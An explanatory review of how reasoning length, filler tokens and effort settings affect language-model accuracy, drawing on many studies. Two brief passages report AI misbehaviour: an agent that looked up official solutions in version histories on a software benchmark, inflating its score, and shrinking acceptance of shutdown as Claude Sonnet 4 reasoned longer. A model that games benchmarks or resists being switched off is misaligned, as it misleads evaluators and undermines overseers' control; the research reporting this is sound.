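Epoch AI reached the same result. If β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of test-time compute, the cheapest split spends a share α/(α + β) on training. This is the formula above with a = α/β. Training gets 54 per cent of the total when a = 1.18, and about 40 per cent when the exchange rate is 4.5 (a = 0.65). One kind of spending would be more than ten times the other only if a were below 0.1 or above 10, and Epoch AI sees no evidence for such extreme values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that, in a model of this type, the best share for training does not depend on the number of problems, although the amount of training does.

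The formula assumes that developers can trade training compute for test-time compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says that this usually works only over a few orders of magnitude. On the hardest questions in Snell and colleagues' study, extra test-time compute helped very little, so a developer who needs those answers has to train a better model, however much compute that takes. If a model already answers in a few tokens, further training can't save any test-time compute.

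The value of *a* can vary along the curve. Epoch AI points out that the result only requires the exchange to hold near the developer's choice. But the gpt-oss models show how much the value of extra tokens can vary between tasks, and one model has to serve many tasks. The amount of training that minimizes total compute for a mix of tasks depends on how often users bring each kind.

Developers also do not know n when they start training, and a cheaper or better model may attract more use. Operations vary in cost. Memory can limit speed more when a model is in use than during training, and computing bought later is usually cheaper, which favours spending less on training now.

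A model is also useful for less time when better ones soon replace it. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one benchmark index falls by a median factor of 73 per year, although estimates vary widely. A developer who expects to replace a model within months should therefore count only the problems it will solve before then, which justify less training than all future demand would.

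## How accuracy changes as one model reasons for longer

Comparisons between models mix the effect of reasoning tokens with differences in training. To separate the two, researchers keep one model's weights fixed and change only how long it reasons. Accuracy usually rises at first and then levels off, and in some experiments it falls.

### Controlling the length

The simplest way to control how long a model reasons is to stop it after a set number of tokens and make it answer. To make the model reason for longer, researchers replace the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", so it goes on writing. Muennighoff and colleagues, who built the open model s1 in 2025, called this pair of techniques *budget forcing*.

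Commercial models usually have an effort setting instead, with levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes effort as an input the model learned to respond to in training. Effort affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads and how much it checks, but it sets no limit on tokens.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how much effort settings vary between developers. Qwen3 enforces a token budget by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget for each problem, while Inkling's developers penalised it for every token, at a rate tied to the effort level. "High" therefore means something different in each model, so effort levels can be compared only within the same model.

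### Why naturally long answers mislead

Harder questions draw longer answers, so accuracy can fall with length even when longer reasoning helps. *Know When to Stop* (2026) sorts a model's ordinary answers by length, finds that accuracy falls steadily as they get longer, and concludes that the extra computation is largely unproductive. But suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then uses 8,000 on each of 100 hard ones and gets 40 right. If it would have solved only 10 of the hard questions with 1,000 tokens each, the extra tokens produced 30 more correct answers, even though accuracy is lower for the longer answers.

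The same problem affects curves that track accuracy as a model reasons. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, asked for an answer every 512 tokens on a separate copy of the reasoning, so the original continued undisturbed. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on the questions still in progress fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. On the questions the model kept working on, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. But the average lost 16.8 points as the model finished other questions and they dropped out, because it had mostly got those right. Across six models, whenever such a curve fell, this change in the mix of questions was the cause.

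Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem, but an attempt may be long because it has gone wrong. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) avoids both problems by cutting off a single piece of reasoning at successive points and sampling answers at each.

### The rise

OpenAI drew wide attention to longer reasoning in 2024 with its model o1. A chart in the announcement showed accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rising steadily with the logarithm of test-time compute. Muennighoff and colleagues developed budget forcing to reproduce this behaviour in their model s1.

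Zhou, Ling and colleagues later used budget forcing on s1 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, each with 32 billion weights (*When More Thinking Hurts*, 2026). The table shows both models' accuracy on 60 AIME problems.

| Reasoning tokens | s1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24.8% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 33.2% | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 47.1% | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 45.8% | 54.9% |

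For the DeepSeek model, doubling the tokens from 2,000 added 8.7 points, the next doubling 7.3 and the last only 1.1.

Newer models keep improving over a wide range of effort levels. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels on its index of benchmarks. The score rose from 58 at low effort, with 13.1 million output tokens, to 66 at maximum effort, with 143.7 million, or about 2.3 points for each doubling of output tokens. The second-highest level scored 65 at a cost of $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the maximum. (Other Claude models, which take over when a request triggers a safety filter, wrote about 4 per cent of the tokens.) On a differently scaled version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57 from low to maximum effort.

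The gain also depends on the type of task. In *GIM* (2026), raising effort from low to medium helped most with spatial, procedural and quantitative tasks. Raising it to high still helped with logic and calculation but helped less with world knowledge. This would make sense if reasoning can derive a result more easily than supply a missing fact.

When a model becomes more accurate by using more tokens, the cause may be something other than better reasoning. Sun and colleagues tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose version histories happened to include the official solutions. GPT-5.6-sol read the official solution in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and in 75 per cent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent, so part of the benefit of higher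 effort had come from looking up the answer.

Extra reasoning effort can also make up for poor memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on interactive puzzles. When the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, though it scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning at all. When the software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level. Much of the gain from extra effort in the first setting apparently came from compensating for the lost reasoning.

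### The plateau

Accuracy can level off because it is already close to the maximum. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models choose the meaning of a word in context, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's accuracy only from 95.0 to 95.6 per cent, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0 to 84.3 per cent.

Accuracy can also level off well below a perfect score when the model lacks something that reasoning cannot provide. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can extract details from images. GPT-5.5 cost nearly a hundred times as much per question at very high effort as with no reasoning, but its accuracy rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost. The models took plenty of reasoning steps but failed to extract the right evidence from the images.

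A third kind of plateau hides a lot of change. Suppose that in each further stretch of reasoning, a model corrects a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. If p is its current accuracy, the change is

g(1 − p) − sp

which is zero when p = g/(g + s). With g at 8 per cent and s at 2 per cent, accuracy settles at 80 per cent, although answers keep changing in both directions. A group of hard questions at 40 per cent gains 4 points in the next stretch. A group of easy ones at 95 per cent loses 1.5 points at exactly the same rates, because it has many more right answers to spoil.

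Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort from high to very high on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computer tasks, and found that it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. The extra effort may not have caused those failures, because an agent that solves a task 80 per cent of the time at both levels will pass at the lower and fail at the higher in 16 per cent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). When Sun and colleagues examined four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

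### The fall after repeated "Wait"

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known decline in accuracy in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. They tested three DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on three sets of mathematics problems, repeatedly appending "Wait" to prolong their reasoning. Every question stayed in the average, so a changing mix of questions cannot explain the results. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models. The smallest solved 82.2 per cent of the GSM8K school problems with its normal 385 tokens, 87.3 per cent with 1,100 tokens and 70.3 per cent with 15,980.

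Ghosal and colleagues argue that longer thinking mainly makes the answers more varied, and that this alone can raise accuracy and then lower it. In their model, answers follow a bell curve whose centre is a distance d from the correct answer, and the reward is another bell curve around the correct answer. If v is the sum of the two curves' variances, the average reward is proportional to

(1/√v) × exp(−d²/2v)

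This is highest when v = d². Widening the spread up to that point brings more answers near the correct one, but widening it further puts more answers far away.

In this example, the correct answer is 12, and any answer from 11.5 to 12.5 counts as right. The table gives the accuracy of two models, one whose answers centre on 10 and one whose answers centre on 12.

| Standard deviation of answers | Centred on 10 | Centred on 12 |
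|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 68% |
| 1 | 6% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 9% | 10% |
| 8 | 5% | 5% |

The first model gets better and then worse, although its typical answer never moves closer to 12. The second only gets worse.

To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. This fits their account, but any process that turned right answers into various wrong ones would also raise entropy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) mentions one such process, in which each reasoning step risks an error and the errors accumulate. The paper itself proposes that the model's limited capacity for attention causes the fall in accuracy.

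A wider spread explains the fall in accuracy on GSM8K more easily than the rise. The model initially got 17.8 per cent of its answers wrong, so to gain 5.1 points it had to correct more than a quarter of those, even if it spoiled no right ones. In the example above, widening the spread never gets more than 12 per cent of the wrongly centred answers right, and it harms the correctly centred ones from the start. Some of the early gain therefore probably came from real corrections, but the example can't rule out spread as the whole explanation, because real answers don't lie along a single line.

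Dividing a token budget among several independent attempts worked better than using it all on one long attempt. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the smallest model scored about 12 points below its normal accuracy on GSM8K when it made one long attempt, and about 10 points above it when the most common answer from several attempts was used.

### Tasks that longer reasoning makes harder

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models, mostly by varying the reasoning budget they requested in the prompt.

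| Task | What went wrong with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Count two objects, ignoring irrelevant mathematics or code | Claude Opus 4 returned to the irrelevant material. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with mathematics and about 80% with code. |
| Answer a trivial question worded like a famous paradox | Models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. |
| Predict students' grades from their habits | Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. |
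| Solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues | In their longest attempts, models tested too many hypotheses and doubted sound deductions. |

These failures depend heavily on the model and the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was not distracted by the irrelevant mathematics, and with irrelevant code it improved as its reasoning budget grew. But it did poorly on questions that resembled a paradox, and did better when extra distracting text made the paradox harder to recognise. In the grades task, a few worked examples in the prompt kept the models focused on hours of study. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

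Gema and colleagues also measured stated attitudes to being switched off. As reasoning budgets grew, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3.

In a second experiment, Gema and colleagues let the models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Accuracy often fell more steeply with length than in the first experiment, where the prompt set the budget. With five irrelevant statements in the counting task, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest, though it had not fallen this way in the first experiment. For the logic puzzles, the researchers suggest that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves. Mistakes could also cause the longer answers, since a model that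 starts with a wrong approach has more to write before it reaches an answer.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested whether models abandon correct answers as they reason for longer, which a fall in average accuracy does not show by itself. They recorded each model's answer at every budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest two levels and 8,000 for the hardest. In the g and s model above, easy problems would also reach this point first, because few wrong answers are left to correct.

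The exact turning points are doubtful. The study's table of changes on AIME is supposed to count all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. That count can only shrink as the starting budget rises, yet the number of right answers lost grows from 31 to 83. The final fall on AIME is also only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. The decline on the science questions of GPQA Diamond is somewhat clearer, from 55.6 per cent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 per cent at 16,000, or about five questions out of 198.

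*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which a model wastes tokens but keeps a correct answer, from harmful overthinking, in which it abandons one. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at each line break and asked for an answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 58.3 per cent of problems but gave it at some point on 91.7 per cent.

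Zhou, Rong and Lin found far less to gain from stopping early. They took 379 places in its reasoning where their smallest model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. The model kept the right answer all four times in 348 of these cases, and accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average. Stopping every attempt at its best moment would have raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

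The studies differ in their models, their tasks and the number of chances to catch a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin checked at most eight times per attempt, whereas Qwen3's reasoning on AIME had an average of 373 steps. Frequent checks also catch lucky guesses. Five independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76 per cent of the time. Luck cannot explain the AIME result, though, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, and because Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on open questions than on multiple choice.

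Stopping a model at its first correct answer requires knowing the correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues instead stopped their models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, and accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent.

A model would not lose right answers in this way if it replaced an answer only when a reliable check favoured the new one. The losses therefore suggest that the model has no such check or that its checks are unreliable, at least on these problems. The model may still consider alternatives. MuZero's search does, and it also played worse with more simulations when its value estimates did not fit the maze.

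### Forced and chosen length

Defenders of longer reasoning can reply that forcing a model to continue puts it in an unusual situation. The model was about to answer, and the word "Wait" may itself suggest that something is wrong. Its training probably included few examples of resuming a finished solution ten times. Forcing the Sokoban agent to wait too long also made it slightly worse.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell when Ghosal and colleagues forced small models to continue reasoning, but held up when Gema and colleagues asked larger models to think for longer. This contrast supports this reply. Zhou, Ling and colleagues object that accuracy declines similarly when answers are naturally long, but they compare answers to different problems, so the decline could arise because harder problems lead to longer answers.

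Developers train current models to use different amounts of effort, and Anthropic says it watches for overthinking during training because overthinking makes the model less effective. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy rises smoothly with reasoning length on eight reasoning benchmarks, but has plateaus and dips on coding tasks. Ghosal and colleagues tested small models whose accuracy on the easier problem sets peaked after one to a few thousand tokens, while Fable 5.1's accuracy was still rising slightly when it used eleven times as many tokens as at its lowest setting.

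Sun and colleagues point out that the training methods developers have disclosed mostly reward particular lengths, and don't ensure that a higher effort setting does at least as well as a lower one on every task. They also cite an agent leaderboard on which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Published effort curves are also biased, because developers choose where they end. A developer has little reason to offer a setting beyond the point where accuracy starts to fall, so even if a curve rises all the way to "max", accuracy could still fall at higher effort.

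## Reasoning replaced by filler, errors or nothing

When a language model reasons for longer, it does more computation and writes more content, such as plans and intermediate results. Either could raise its accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless text, train models on reasoning from other problems, or leave the reasoning out. They also replace single sentences in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

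### What a meaningless token can add

A transformer runs all its layers at every token, so extra tokens let it do more computation in parallel, even if they are all dots. But information only moves upwards through the layers, so a calculation spread over dots can't have more sequential steps than one forward pass allows.

Tokens that carry results allow longer chains of dependent steps than dots do, because a written result goes through all the layers again in the next run. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as the state that carries a process from one run of the network to the next. In a model with L layers, dots allow at most L dependent steps, while n written results allow up to about n × L.

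Imagine a network with three layers that can do one arithmetic operation per layer at each position. To work out

(6×7 + 8×9) − (2×3 + 4×5)

it needs seven operations but only three rounds: four products, two sums and a difference. A single position can do only three operations, so the network needs more positions, and dots can provide them. Dots do not help with

((((((2+3)×4)−5)×6)+7)×8)−9

because each of its seven operations needs the result of the one before. The network could still solve it by writing down its result after every third operation.

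### Filler in older and newer models

In 2023, Goyal and colleagues trained models with "pause" tokens that gave them extra positions before answering. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this improved results on several benchmarks when the tokens were present from the start of training, but that results were mixed when they were added only at the end. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. A Redwood Research post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

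In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) warned against assuming that larger models would fail too. They found that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked examples that solved the same task in steps that could run in parallel.

Many recent models benefit from filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a sequence of numbers ("1 2 3 ...", up to 300) after the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models similarly. Brauer and colleagues tested open-weight models on tasks with known intermediate results.

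| Task | Model | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy competition mathematics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | Greenblatt |
| Nested arithmetic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| Nested arithmetic | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
| Four-digit multiplication | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Four-digit multiplication | GLM-5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
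| Adding two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |

Repeating the question also raised scores. Five copies raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems to 51.2 per cent, and ten copies raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on nested arithmetic to 68.3 per cent, although counting had lowered it. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so repetition may help by letting every word in the second copy draw on the whole question.

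The prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, which might have made the models try harder. To test this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but did not supply it. The model scored 45.8 per cent, almost the same as without filler. With filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4 per cent, so the tokens themselves made the difference.

Counting to 300 provided only about an eighth of the gain that Opus 4.5 got from reasoning. With a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens, the model solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems. Counting to 3,000 did no better than counting to 300.

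### What the model does with the filler

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 by passing activations from the middle layers straight to the model's output stage, much as researchers read out a chess network's preferred move after each layer. One task asked the model to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

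To test whether the answer depended on this content, they ran the model on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced the stored values that later tokens could read from one question's filler with those from the other's. This raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's possible next tokens, and in 13 per cent of pairs the model gave that answer. In the task with two facts, replacing the values at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93 per cent of the effect of replacing them at all positions.

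Filler doubled DeepSeek V3's score on the systems of equations, even though each value depends on the one before. This is consistent with the limit on dependent steps, because the chains have only a few steps and the model has about 60 layers. Without filler, the intermediate values formed in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they formed in the same order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to give the model more room for a calculation that already fits into one pass. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on averaged pictures from a single task, so it is suggestive rather than exact.

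Filler can improve a model's answers without adding computation about the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and the filler still helped with multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples. Those positions could not have done any calculation about the question, so the researchers suggest that the filler changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the shift in token positions mattered.

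The effect also depends on the wording of the filler. The kinds of filler that harmed Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no examples helped it most when the prompt had ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90 per cent to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that spaces, full stops and similar characters raised multiple-choice scores by up to 12.4 points, mostly in smaller models, but that a large number of padding tokens severely harmed most of them. A rise in accuracy with filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden calculation unless researchers also examine the activations.

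### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Models can also be trained on reasoning that is wrong for the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Some learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others were trained to write a trace before the path, which was a record of an A* search listing each square the algorithm considered. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze.

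The table shows how often models trained on 500,000 mazes without loops found a valid path.

| Training examples | Same type of maze | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 0% |
| Traces from other mazes and correct paths | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The difference was larger for models trained on another type of maze, which allowed loops. Those trained on correct traces solved 56.2 per cent of new mazes of that type. Those trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1 per cent, although they never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. The large gain over training on paths alone therefore did not depend on a correct search.

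When the researchers trained models on a mixture of shuffled and unshuffled traces, accuracy fell as the shuffled share rose, then recovered as that share approached 100 per cent. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. Accuracy may dip because a model trained on a mixture can neither rely on its trace nor safely ignore it.

Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right path after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths made this more common in the models trained on mazes with loops. Their accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Trace validity is a strict measure because a single illegal step makes a trace invalid, even though the trace may still contain much useful information.

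In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on shuffled traces computed for longer before answering, but they had also seen far more text about mazes in training, including which squares lie next to each other. So the results do not show that the extra computing at test time caused the improvement. Researchers could separate the two effects by making a trained model skip the trace and answer at once. If accuracy stayed high, the improvement would come from what the model learned in training.

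The result also does not mean that language models ignore what they write. Training on shuffled traces teaches a model that its trace has nothing to do with the problem, whereas rewarding correct answers after useful reasoning encourages a model to learn that its trace is relevant. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned an existing language model with 8 billion weights on the mazes, but that training also taught it that the traces were irrelevant.

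### Skipping the thinking stage

Reasoning models usually write a long exploratory passage and then a tidy solution. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, made a DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights skip the exploratory passage. They filled the thinking section with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and let the model continue from there.

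On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model without thinking did about as well as with it and used less than a third of the tokens. On most other benchmarks it did worse on a single attempt, but it caught up when a problem counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded.

With a tight limit of 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3 per cent of a set of competition problems without thinking and 28.9 per cent with it. A model that starts with a long exploration often hasn't reached a solution by the time the researchers force it to answer at 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

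A model that skips the thinking stage still writes a step-by-step solution, in which it can record intermediate results and build on them. The comparison therefore measures only the value of exploring and double-checking before the solution. The immediate answers in Greenblatt's tests are a better baseline for measuring the value of written reasoning as a whole.

### Sentences that change the answer

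If only the amount of computation mattered, replacing one reasoning sentence with another should make little difference to the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer. They found that how much models relied on their written reasoning varied with model size and task.

This method can miss the sentences that matter most. A sentence that sets a good plan may not improve the answer until the model has carried out the plan, so an answer forced immediately after it will still be wrong. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place, and selected those where the new sentence had a different meaning. If p is an answer's share of the first group and p′ its share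 of the second, the sentence's importance is

Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

summed over the possible answers. Suppose a model answers 19 in 80 per cent of continuations with a sentence and 30 per cent without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

They applied this to a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, including backtracking, mattered more than those that recalled facts or calculated. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences, and they seemed the most important when the researchers forced an immediate answer. But an earlier plan had often determined which calculations the model would do.

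In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. In the 13th sentence of its reasoning, it switched to converting the number to decimal. The result, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 bits. The model later detected the mismatch, checked its arithmetic, and found that it had counted a leading zero. The 13th sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that ended correctly, but when the model was forced to answer right after that sentence, it was always wrong.

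Because a replacement sentence also gives the model tokens to compute with and is followed by further reasoning, the difference must come mainly from what the sentence contains. The study covers only 20 pieces of reasoning on ten problems, each of which the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Single sentences have the most influence when the answer could go either way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence from more varied problems that reflection mostly confirms the first answer and rarely changes it.

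Replacing a sentence can also underestimate its importance, because the model may express the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures the effect of keeping an idea out of the rest of the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures only how earlier steps affect one particular later sentence, without generating new continuations.

### Answers settled in advance

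Sometimes the model could have answered before it started reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by training probes to read the final answer from the activations, forcing the model to answer early, and having another language model judge from the text whether the reasoning model had reached an answer.

On MMLU, a broad test of mostly recall questions, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. In one of these, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On the much harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually together.

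Backtracking and other changes of direction were about twice as frequent per step in the less confident responses (0.045 versus 0.020). This fits the finding that such sentences matter on problems where the answer is open. But the researchers found that neither the text nor the probe's reading consistently changed first, so the text may sometimes follow an internal change rather than cause it.

A model can also settle on an action before it reasons. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning tokens. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

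However, a successful probe may detect the next word and not a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested probes just before a model named a wrong candidate in a puzzle. One probe predicted that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, but a probe trained on the final answer was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. In another model reasoning about MMLU questions, though, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The concern also matters less for Boppana and colleagues' main result, because forced answers showed the same pattern as the probes.

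### Differences between tasks

On recall questions, a capable model often has the answer before it reasons, and the written reasoning adds little. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas in which thinking gives little or no benefit. *AdaptThink* (2025) finds that skipping thinking can even improve accuracy on simple problems.

Filler, which gives a model extra computation without content, helps most with short calculations that nearly fit into one forward pass, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, adding two recalled numbers or solving a small system of equations. The gains depend heavily on the model, and some come from side effects of the filler.

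Most of the benefit of written reasoning comes from its content when a problem has many dependent steps or several plausible approaches, as in competition mathematics. Adding more filler does not provide the same benefit on these problems, and a single change of plan can determine the answer. The maze experiments are an exception. Correct traces were unnecessary there even though the task seems to require search, but those models had learned not to depend on correct traces.

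These boundaries move as models improve. Boppana and colleagues could read the largest DeepSeek model's answers to MMLU questions almost at once, while the answers of a version with 1.5 billion weights became readable mainly in the second half of its reasoning. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of nested arithmetic without reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2 per cent of problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 per cent. A later model can thus do in a single pass steps that an earlier one has to write out.

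## Does a gain from more deliberation show inner trial?

People often infer that a system thinks before it acts from the fact that it does better when it has longer. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The system does better when it computes for longer.
2. Inner trial would make it do better.
3. Nothing else would plausibly do so.
4. The system therefore tries out courses of action internally.

Researchers can measure whether the first step is true, and the second is usually true. The third is the weak step because a system can gain from extra time in several ways other than inner trial.

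### Other ways to gain from time

More deliberation could help an agent even if it only ever extended a single route, because information may need time to travel, as it does across the Sokoban agent's board.

A computation may also need time to settle. The maze networks repeat the same correction until the path stops changing. This is much like dead-end filling, which solves a maze without trying out routes.

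Language models can also gain in other ways. If a model's typical answer is wrong, more varied answers will include the right one more often, even though the model has not improved any of them. Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but in the models that researchers have examined, this extra computation represented parts of a calculation, not alternative courses of action. An agent with more time may also find an existing answer, as GPT-5.6-sol did when it read official solutions in a project's version history.

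These explanations are all compatible with inner trial. The Sokoban agent, for example, both spreads information across the board and drops blocked routes. But if spreading information alone would produce a gain, we cannot infer from the gain that the agent also drops routes.

### Averaging out noise

A system can also gain by averaging out random errors. Suppose it has to choose between two options and receives samples of evidence, each consisting of a constant signal m in favour of the right option plus a random error with standard deviation s. Over n samples, the signal adds up to nm. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is only s√n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

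nm / (s√n) = √n × m/s

If the errors follow a bell curve and the system chooses by the sign of the total, its accuracy is Φ(√n × m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table shows an invented case in which the signal is a fifth of the typical error.

| Samples | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 64 | 1.6 | 95% |

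The ratio rises with the square root of the number of samples. Accuracy above chance rises this way only at first, doubling from 8 to 16 points with the first fourfold increase in samples, and then levels off as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Many language models also improve and then plateau as they reason for longer, so we cannot infer the cause from that shape.

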